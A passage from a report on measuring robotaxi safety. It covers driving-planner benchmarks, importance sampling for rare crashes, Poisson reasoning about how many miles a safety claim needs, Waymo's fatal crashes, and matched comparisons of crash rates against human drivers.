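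These tests cover only emergencies that another road user starts. They would probably have missed the fault in Austin, because driving past a stopped school bus is the car's own error.

### Weighting the results by how often each case occurs

The share of tests that a car fails says little about how often it will crash on the road, because evaluators choose hard cases on purpose. To estimate a road rate, they have to weight each result by how common the case is. Here is an invented campaign of 300 cut-ins:

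| Type of cut-in | Number per 10,000 on the road | Test runs | Test crashes | Expected crashes per 10,000 on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 99 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Severe | 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 21 | 1.19 |

The car crashed in 7% of the tests but would crash in about 0.012% of real cut-ins. It crashed only once in the hard test cases, but most of the expected crashes on the road are in hard cases because these are 99 times as common as severe ones.

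The zero in the first row is the least reliable number in the table. A hundred runs without a crash are compatible with a crash probability as high as 3%, and at that rate gentle cut-ins would cause nearly 300 crashes per 10,000. A weighted estimate therefore requires very strong evidence about the easy, common cases, which evaluators find least interesting to test.

Waymo's library has no such weights. Kusano and colleagues state that the library is not meant to estimate a crash rate, so a pass shows how the car compares with the reference driver in the chosen scenarios, but not how often the car will crash.

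### Replayed logs and closed-loop simulation

The easiest way to test a planner is to replay a recording of human driving and compare the path the planner proposes with the path the human took. This is open-loop testing, in which the planner never controls the car. In closed-loop simulation, the planner's choices move the car, and the planner must respond to the situations those choices create.

A planner can score well on replayed logs but crash in closed-loop simulation. Suppose it steers 10 centimetres too far right every half second. On a replayed log, each new decision starts from the human's position in the middle of the lane, so the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. In closed loop, the errors add up. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane after about four and a half seconds. In practice it may leave the lane sooner,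 because a planner trained on well-centred human driving has had few examples of driving near the edge.

A planner can also score well on a log by copying the human without understanding the scene. When a recorded driver slows for a red light, a planner that predicts the car will keep slowing comes close to the human's path. In closed loop, where the planner controls the car, no human begins the braking, so the planner drives through the light. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on a popular dataset.

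Wang and colleagues also compared published results for seven planners. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system, had the lowest path error, 0.73, but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had a larger path error, 0.92, and the best driving score, 65.9. Across all seven planners, the correlation between path error and driving score was weak and could easily have been due to chance.

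nuPlan is a simulator built on more than a thousand hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners on nuPlan in closed loop. But *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's own results, warns that this kind of planner may have had an unfair advantage because the simulated traffic followed much the same rules.

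Unrealistic road users are a problem in every simulator. Cars replayed from recordings cannot react, so if the tested car waits longer than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Rule-based cars usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts their speed based mostly on the vehicle ahead. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced these rule-based cars with simulated drivers that had learned from recordings, and ran the same planner against each kind of traffic. The planner's collision rate was 1.45% among the learned drivers, 1.53% among replayed cars and 2.33% among rule-based ones, so changing only the simulated traffic can raise a planner's collision rate by about 60%. The learned drivers also matched the real distribution of times to collision far better.

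### What the driving benchmarks count

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a common score, which lets researchers compare planners. Three families dominate published work.

| Benchmark | How the test runs | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Closed loop; other cars replay recordings or follow simple rules | Collisions, time to collision, progress, comfort |
| NAVSIM v1 | One four-second plan; other road users replay recordings | At-fault collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress, comfort |
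| NAVSIM v2 | A second stage adds synthetic scenes near where the first plan ends | As v1, plus traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping |
| Bench2Drive | Closed loop over 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine | Route completed, with a deduction for each infraction; share of routes with none |

NAVSIM v1 is not really closed-loop, since the planner acts once and nothing reacts to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes it as open-loop testing with simulation-based measures. Its score for each scene is

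score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) ÷ 12

where NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Each runs from 0 to 1. An at-fault crash with another vehicle sets NC to 0 and wipes out the whole score. A car that simply stays where it is, safely and comfortably, gets 7 ÷ 12, or 58 points out of 100.

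Bench2Drive scores each route by taking the percentage the car completes and multiplying it by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 points. The driving score is the average over all routes. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without an infraction.

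These are some of the results that researchers had published by May 2026:

| Planner | Uses a language model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 86.0 | 67.3% |
| TF++ with a collision-warning module | Yes | 87.0 | 72.0% |
| DiffRefiner | No | 87.1 | 71.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | No | 89.2 | 70.0% |

The driving score makes these systems look safer than they are. SparseDriveV2 averages about 89 points, of which 70 come from the 70% of routes on which it succeeds and 19 from the 30% on which it fails. A failed route therefore scores about 64 points on average, roughly the score for hitting another vehicle and driving on. The success rate is a better measure for safety evaluators, although it treats a timeout and a collision alike.

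Language models were first used in these tests as advisers. In *LLM-Assist* (2024), adding GPT-3 to a rule-based planner that already scored about 92 on nuPlan reduced the number of dangerous scenarios by 11%. SimLingo instead drives with a vision-language model, which takes in both camera images and text. The TF++ result comes from *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trained a vision-language module to recognise impending collisions. Both do about as well as the best planners without language, but neither has a clear lead. With 220 routes, a success rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so the top four are practically tied.

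### Tuning to the test

Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers learn what it rewards, as the TF++ paper acknowledges. Bench2Drive's routes are only about 150 metres long, each contains exactly one dangerous situation, and the planners have already seen the test towns in training. These conditions resemble those of a robotaxi confined to familiar streets, so the results do not show how a planner would perform in a new town.

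Individual measures can reward the wrong behaviour. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that cars that crawl or get stuck receive high comfort scores on Bench2Drive. The planner with the best comfort score in the paper's comparison completed only 7% of routes successfully.

One remedy is to add situations that developers have not tuned for. Fail2Drive, which *BLUE* (2026) uses to test a vision-language driver, pairs 100 standard routes with 100 rare and difficult ones. AlpaSim generates photorealistic camera images as the car moves, which tests perception more realistically than a game engine does. Both help until developers tune to them too. A regulator could keep its scenarios secret, but then outsiders could not check whether they were fair.

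Comparing planners' results across benchmarks is another check. Wang and colleagues found eight planners with both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores, and the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score on NAVSIM but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say its cautious driving attracted penalties for going too slowly. This is doubtful because, as they explain, the version of Bench2Drive they used leaves slow driving out of the driving score. Both benchmarks are simulations, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the planners would perform on real roads.

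### Finding a one-in-a-million crash

A good driving system crashes so rarely that even a simulator struggles to measure it. Let *p* be the probability that a run ends in a crash. The plain method counts the crashes in *n* runs and divides:

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The standard error, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% requires *np* = 100, so the evaluator must see about 100 crashes. If *p* is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

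Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. The evaluator draws runs from an altered distribution *q*, in which dangerous events are more common than in the real distribution *P*, and then gives each run a weight to correct for this:

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

If a crash is a thousand times more common under *q* than in real driving, it counts as a thousandth of a crash. This weighting cancels the oversampling, so the estimate is correct on average.

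Suppose a reckless cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 simulated runs and the car crashes in 1% of those, so the true probability of such a crash is one in a million per run. The evaluator changes the simulation so that half of all runs contain the cut-in, and corrects for this by giving each of those runs a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, which is also one in a million. The relative error is about 10%, and reaching it without changing the simulation would take about 5,000 times as many runs.

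Tests in realistic traffic are hard to design because testers must know which car should misbehave, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to make this choice (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Most moments in traffic are harmless and useless for learning about crashes, so the researchers cut them from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. Their tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary tests. They also tried the method with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using virtual traffic.

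The Michigan campaign builds on this work. At each moment, the simulator identifies the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest threat. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make a given move by the probability that the move would cause a crash, then makes the moves with the highest products more likely. The other vehicles drive normally. After about 3,500 laps of the simulated track, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

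That result is a poor test of importance sampling because Autoware crashes so often that plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The method becomes essential only when testing a system as safe as a human, which would need 33 million miles of plain simulation to produce as many crashes.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss dangers the evaluator doesn't suspect. Suppose the car in the cut-in example has a second, unsuspected fault that causes a crash in one of every million ordinary runs, raising the true crash probability to two in a million. The evaluator makes only 10,000 ordinary runs, so there is a 99% chance that the fault never appears and the estimate stays at one in a million, with an estimated error of only 10%. If the fault does appear once, that crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 100 in a million. The average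 over many campaigns would be correct, but nobody runs that many. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) recommends sampling around every likely kind of dangerous event, but this works only for the kinds the evaluator can find.

The Michigan simulator is vulnerable to this problem because it uses a model of human driving to predict which moves will cause a crash, and software may fail in situations that a human would handle easily. On one lap, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. The team noticed because this happened in full view, but a model based on human driving would probably not have selected that situation for testing.

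### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, collected records of fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and reconstructed the 72 that were suitable. They worked out how each vehicle had moved before the impact, then replaced one human driver at a time with the Waymo software. They also noted whether the replaced driver had initiated the crash with an unexpected move or had been responding to someone else's.

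The 72 crashes produced 91 simulations. No crash occurred in the 52 where Waymo replaced the initiator. In the 39 where it replaced the responder, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% were unchanged, and in all of these another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the original drivers were impaired, and software that cannot get drunk and obeys traffic signals will not repeat what they did. The simulations also cover only crashes that humans caused, so they cannot reveal crashes that software might cause but a human would not. Scanlon and colleagues add that they ran each simulation only once, worked from police records, and had so few crashes that a developer who relied on them might fit the software to those particular cases.

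The responder result is more informative, but it compares Waymo with drivers who died or killed someone. In a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared it with the attentive reference driver instead. They took the 16 conflicts in which Waymo's car had needed an emergency manoeuvre and had the reference driver take over from the same speed and position.

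| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 events could easily be due to chance. The injury result is stronger because the risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's car than with the reference driver in all 16 events.

The two studies together also suggest that emergency reactions were the smaller part of the benefit. Waymo avoided 32 crashes as the responder, and only 12 of those were among the 16 emergencies. In the other 20, the car's ordinary driving seems to have prevented an emergency. As in the Santa Monica crash, the comparison with the reference driver leaves out this earlier driving. It could therefore understate Waymo's advantage over people, or fail to detect that a car regularly drives itself into emergencies.

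### Do simulated crash rates predict road rates?

The closest match between a simulated and a real crash rate comes from Michigan, where the simulated human drivers at Mcity crash 2.93 times per million miles and real drivers in the state crash 3.00 times. The simulated drivers crash because Liu and colleagues made them occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the team adjusted how often this happens until the simulated crashes matched the real statistics. The match therefore does not show that the simulator would give the right crash rate for an automated car, which makes different kinds of mistakes.

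Autoware's own rate of 3.01 per thousand miles is also uncertain because the team gave the software the exact position of every object instead of making it interpret sensor data. This ruled out errors like the misjudged speed in the left turn described earlier, so the rate with real sensors would probably be higher. The team also drove a real car running Autoware around the track among virtual traffic, again without its perception software. They saw crashes like those in the simulation but did not publish a rate to compare.

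Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The targets are soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, which the car can hit without harm. To pass, the simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error overstates the risk. These tests are good evidence about the simulator in those scenarios, but weaker evidence about high-speed conflicts with other vehicles, which are too dangerous to stage this way.

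Simulation can also help estimate how many crashes safety drivers prevent, a problem raised at the start of this report. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo restarts the software in simulation from the moment a safety driver takes over and checks whether the car would have hit anything. In 6.1 million miles in 2019, the company counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. If the simulations are right, the safety drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%. But this estimate depends on how the simulator models other people's reactions, which nobody can check for a crash that never happened.

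*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide that a system is ready. None of the studies described here compares the crash rate a simulator predicted for an automated car with the rate the same software later had on the road. Until a company publishes that comparison, a simulated crash rate is better suited to finding faults and ranking software versions than to predicting how many people a fleet will injure.

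## How many miles a safety claim needs

The most direct way to learn how often a fleet hurts people is to count the injuries and deaths as it drives. Measuring the death rate this way takes a very long time because even human drivers rarely kill anyone. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet can therefore drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

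### The arithmetic of rare events

The usual tool is the Poisson model, which assumes that crashes occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate per mile. Multiplying that rate by the miles driven gives the expected number of crashes, *m*. The probability of seeing exactly *k* crashes is then

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Suppose a fleet averages two serious crashes a year. In any one year it has a 14% chance of none, a 27% chance of one, a 27% chance of two and a 32% chance of three or more. A clean year followed by a year with four crashes may look like a collapse in safety, but luck alone could easily produce it.

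For *k* = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−m), which leads to a useful shortcut. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. Its true rate is probably not zero, so the evaluator looks for the highest rate *r* that still fits the record reasonably well. By convention, that is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives 30 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than 1 per 10 million miles.

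In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the death rate for human drivers. Setting 3/n equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives *n* = 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive at least that far without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

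Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread objected that the number of years depends entirely on the size of the fleet. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, more than 80% of them in the previous 18 months. But Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that no company could drive that far *before* release, and Waymo's experience supports it, because the company accumulated its miles by running the service whose safety was in question.

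### No deaths in 50 million miles

The full paper behind the IIHS results described earlier, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), provides a closer human comparison. It reports 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on surface streets in the urban areas where Waymo operated, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the RAND figure. Part of the gap arises because RAND counts deaths and this paper counts vehicles, so a two-car collision that kills one person adds one to RAND's count and two to this one. Since a fleet's record also consists of its own vehicles' crashes, the vehicle rate is the right one to use.

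Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the same period, 2021 to 2024, without a fatal crash. At the human rate, the expected number of fatal crashes is 50 × 0.022 = 1.1, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−1.1), or about one third. That probability would be 11% for a fleet twice as deadly as human drivers and 80% for one five times safer. The record is therefore only weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers.

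### The fatal crashes so far

At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce an expected 6.0 fatal crashes. The probability of having none would be only 0.25%, so a record with no fatal crashes would have been strong evidence of a lower rate. However, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), an article on a Texas injury firm's website, lists three fatal crashes through August 2026, each involving an empty Waymo car.

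NBC Bay Area described a crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, as the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car. A speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars, including a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*.

The second was in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713*, its car had slowed to 8 mph and was signalling a right turn into a parking lot, where a pedestrian was crossing the entrance. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that another vehicle hit the rider less than a second later and drove away.

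On August 7, 2026, an SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone in Dallas hit a man who had walked into the road and threw him about 30 feet into a Waymo's lane. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car had detected him from about 150 feet away and braked from 24 mph to about 5 mph. The man hit the car's left rear side and later died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

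The calculation includes only the first two crashes, because the Dallas crash happened after June 2026 and outside the five metropolitan areas where the 271 million miles were driven. That leaves 2 fatal crashes against the 6.0 expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the difference is not quite statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

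A confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail because it gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. For a count of 2, the upper end is 7.2 expected crashes, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. The lower end is 0.24 expected crashes, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. Dividing both by 6.0, the number expected at the human rate, gives a fatal-crash rate between 96% below the human rate and 21% above it, with a best estimate of 67% below. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

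The figure of 6.0 is approximate because Waymo drives a different mix of cities and streets from the human drivers in the IIHS data. The chance of two or fewer would be 12% if the right number were 5, and 1% if it were 8. Empty cars also help Waymo's record because they have no occupants who could die. About half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues analysed were empty.

In all three crashes, another vehicle appears to have started the fatal sequence. Counting Waymo's record as zero for that reason would be fair only if the human figure left out the same kind of crash. If half of the human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes were also in crashes that another vehicle started, the expected number would fall to 3, and there would be a 5% chance of seeing zero at the human rate. This way of counting is more favourable to Waymo but gives about the same strength of evidence.

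The fatal-crash rate is now very unlikely to be several times the human rate, and it is more likely than not to be lower. We cannot tell from the deaths alone how much lower.

### Why smaller crashes give answers sooner

If human drivers would have had *m* crashes over a fleet's miles, and the fleet avoids a share *A* of them, it has A × m fewer crashes. Crash counts vary by about √m by chance. The reduction is detectable only when its ratio to that variation, A × √m, is large enough, so the required *m*, and with it the required mileage, grows with 1/A². Detecting a reduction half as large takes roughly four times as many miles.

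The more common a type of crash is, the fewer miles a fleet needs to reach the required *m*. The table gives the approximate mileage at which a fleet would have an 80% chance of passing a 5% test if it really were safer by the amount shown. The fatal crash rate comes from Teoh and colleagues, and the other rates come from Waymo's human benchmarks for its five areas.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles if 20% safer | Miles if 50% safer | Miles if 80% safer |
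|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.022 | 6.5 billion | 880 million | 286 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 690 million | 92 million | 30 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 89 million | 12 million | 4 million |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 38 million | 5 million | 2 million |

Waymo long ago drove more miles than the last three figures in the right-hand column, which is why it can report clear reductions in injury and airbag crashes but not in deaths. A small reduction in the death rate is practically impossible to demonstrate. Using the lower national death rate, Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement and 215 billion to demonstrate a 5% one. The human death rate would also change during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

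In a comparison of Waymo with human drivers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller count. Chance contributes an error of about 1.4% to a human total of 4,895 and about 70% to a Waymo total of 2. So although some people object that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles Americans drive each year, the difference doesn't matter much.

A better objection is that fewer injuries may not mean proportionally fewer deaths. In the human figures above, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. Waymo's published results imply three such crashes in 271 million miles, and two of the three were fatal if they include the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but a higher share of fatal crashes is plausible, because a fleet that avoids most of the crashes it could cause will mainly have crashes that other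 people cause, and more of those may be violent.

### New software, new cities and freeways

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but every software release can change it. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, correctly arguing that most of the miles are recent and that dividing them would weaken the statistics. But pooling can hide a bad release. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 75 airbag crashes, or 0.3 per million. A new release triples the rate and has 9 crashes in its first 10 million miles. The pooled rate rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, which is easy to miss. Judged separately, the new release has 9 crashes, compared with the 3 expected at the old rate. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be only a 0.4% chance of 9 or more crashes.

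So an evaluator should publish a pooled rate for the fleet's overall effect and a separate rate for each major release. The separate rates are useful only for common crashes. At the human rate, ten million miles would produce 0.2 fatal crashes, so a release could be several times deadlier than its predecessor and be replaced before it had a fatal crash.

New cities raise the same problem. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 and reports no serious-injury crashes there, which it lists as a rate 100% below the human benchmark. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The result is encouraging mainly because it agrees with those from larger cities. The human benchmark for these crashes is also nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a rate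 that is good in San Francisco could be mediocre in Phoenix.

There is almost no safety evidence for freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its results because it has driven too few miles on them. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, freeways and interstates accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements. Surface-street miles can show that the software detects other vehicles and predicts their movements well, but they include few situations like a construction closure at 65 mph.

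### One fault in every car

The model's other assumption is that failures are independent of one another. When one human driver misreads a flooded road, that doesn't make other drivers more likely to misread it. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them, as happened with the school buses in Austin. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected standing water and slowed, but then drove into it and was swept into a creek. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to The Dallas Express' *Waymo's robotaxi problem is getting harder to ignore*.

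When all the cars in a fleet share a fault, a clean record can be nearly worthless as evidence about disasters. For example, a flaw might appear only in a rare kind of storm, about once per 5 billion fleet miles, and kill 50 people when it does. That averages one death per 100 million miles, about the national rate for human drivers. But the fleet would have a 95% chance of driving 271 million miles without the flaw appearing. For this kind of risk the evaluator should count storms, because a thousand cars in one storm are closer to a single trial than to a thousand independent ones.

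### Checking until the result looks good

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the evaluator runs it once, at a point chosen in advance. But robotaxi companies and their critics look at the numbers continually.

An evaluator who checks after every mile, and declares a fleet safer than human drivers the first time it passes the test, gives the fleet several chances to pass by luck. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass at 136 million miles with no deaths, 215 million with one, 286 million with two or 352 million with three. With these four chances, the probability of a false declaration by 352 million miles is about 11%, more than double the test's nominal 5%.

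Waymo was at 271 million miles with two deaths, close to one of these thresholds, so the date of an announcement could matter. The company says it publishes its benchmarks in advance and evaluates an outcome once it has driven enough miles according to an earlier calculation. This is a good safeguard, and it would be stronger if Waymo also published the required mileage in advance. Critics also need to decide in advance when to evaluate the rate, because recalculating it just after each fatal crash tends to overestimate it.

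### Using what is already known

Nobody judges a fleet from its deaths alone. Bayesian statistics combines a prior judgement with new data, and for Poisson counts the calculation is easy. The evaluator expresses the prior judgement as if it were a record of *a* deaths in *b* miles. After *x* further deaths in *n* miles, the estimated rate is

(a + x) ÷ (b + n)

Suppose a hopeful evaluator counts the injury results and Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes as equivalent to 1 fatal crash in 100 million miles. Adding Waymo's actual record of 2 in 271 million miles gives 3 in 371 million, or 0.8 per 100 million, with a 1% probability that Waymo's true rate is above the human rate of 2.2. A sceptic who worries about undiscovered software faults starts instead with 4 in 100 million. The same calculation then gives 1.6 per 100 million, which is still below the human rate, but with an 18% probability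 that the true rate is above it.

The same formula can give less weight to miles driven on older software. An evaluator who considers those miles half as relevant to the current release can enter them as 1 fatal crash in 136 million miles.

The hopeful evaluator and the sceptic both calculate correctly, but they disagree about how much simulations and injury counts reveal about deaths, and 271 million miles are too few to settle the disagreement. After a billion miles with seven fatal crashes, both would put the probability that the fleet is deadlier than human drivers below one in a thousand, provided that the software and the roads had stayed much the same.

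## Comparing driverless crash rates with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough that 271 million driverless miles allow a clear comparison with human drivers, provided that the human benchmark counts the same kind of event, which it usually doesn't. A robotaxi company has had to report a scraped bumper to the federal government, while most people who scrape a bumper don't report it. Depending on how an evaluator handles this difference, the same Waymo record can look 83% worse or 88% better than that of human drivers.

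### Matching the two sides

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 recommendations for comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers after the fact. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its 15 authors came from universities, insurers and the industry, including Waymo and Cruise.

A comparison of crash rates should start with a narrow question, such as whether a driverless fleet has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same area. "Is this system safer than human drivers?" is too broad because it doesn't specify an outcome, place or group of drivers. The evaluator then has to use the same type of crash, reporting threshold, roads and places, and unit for both groups.

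The type of crash matters because a reduction in one type may not bring an equal reduction in another, just as fewer injuries may not mean proportionally fewer deaths. Some outcomes that look objective can also bias the comparison. Counting crashes in which a vehicle was towed, for example, can make robotaxis look worse, because they are often towed after a light knock disables a sensor, whereas a person would have driven the car away.

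Human crash rates vary so much between roads and places that the human benchmark should reflect where the fleet drives. If a fleet drives only on city streets, the evaluator should exclude freeways from the human data. If it also drives a little on freeways, the evaluator can weight the human rates by the fleet's mix of street and freeway miles. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles on streets and once per million on freeways. For a fleet that drives 90% of its miles on streets and the rest on freeways, the benchmark is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 crashes per million miles.

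As with fatal crashes, a fleet's record should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, and using the number of crashes instead is the easiest mistake to make. US police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 2022, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If an evaluator used 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as them.

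Scanlon and colleagues also recommend using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over the same distance when the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting figure is 750,000.

The checklist requires the driverless and human data to match in reporting rules and units, but only recommends matching driving conditions, because nobody publishes human mileage by weather or driver sobriety. Where a mismatch remains, the checklist suggests testing how much it changes the result, or choosing the assumption that makes the driverless fleet look worse.

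### What companies and drivers report

Most of the crash data on driverless cars comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 mainly to find defects. It requires companies to report crashes on public roads if a system above Level 1 was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. Originally, companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car. In one reported crash, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

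An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 added damage thresholds close to those for police reports. A company's count of reports should have dropped after that date even if its cars drove as before, so a chart of total reports that spans the change can't show whether safety improved.

Human drivers report much less. California and Texas require a police report when damage exceeds $1,000, and Arizona when it exceeds $300, but many people ignore these rules. NHTSA researchers estimate that over half of all crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. An evaluator can correct for this by raising the human count. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is the police count divided by 0.68, or 1.47 times as many. Evaluators can also remove the fleet's trivial crashes, or count only events that are hard to hide, such as airbag deployments.

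The order does not require mileage reports, so its data alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) classifies such incident reports as a way to identify safety events. It applies the stronger label of comparative evidence only to studies that add exposure data.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues, whose IIHS study supplied the human fatal-crash rate used earlier, removed the trivial crashes. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report the same crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They also excluded 239 that happened off public roads, occurred during manual driving, or involved no real crash, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to use.

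The three researchers read the narratives of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled other cases by discussion. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups.

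Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. In the same urban areas, excluding freeways, police recorded about 900,000 human-driven vehicles in crashes over 222 billion miles. Driverless Waymos were in 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human-driven vehicles. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

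| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

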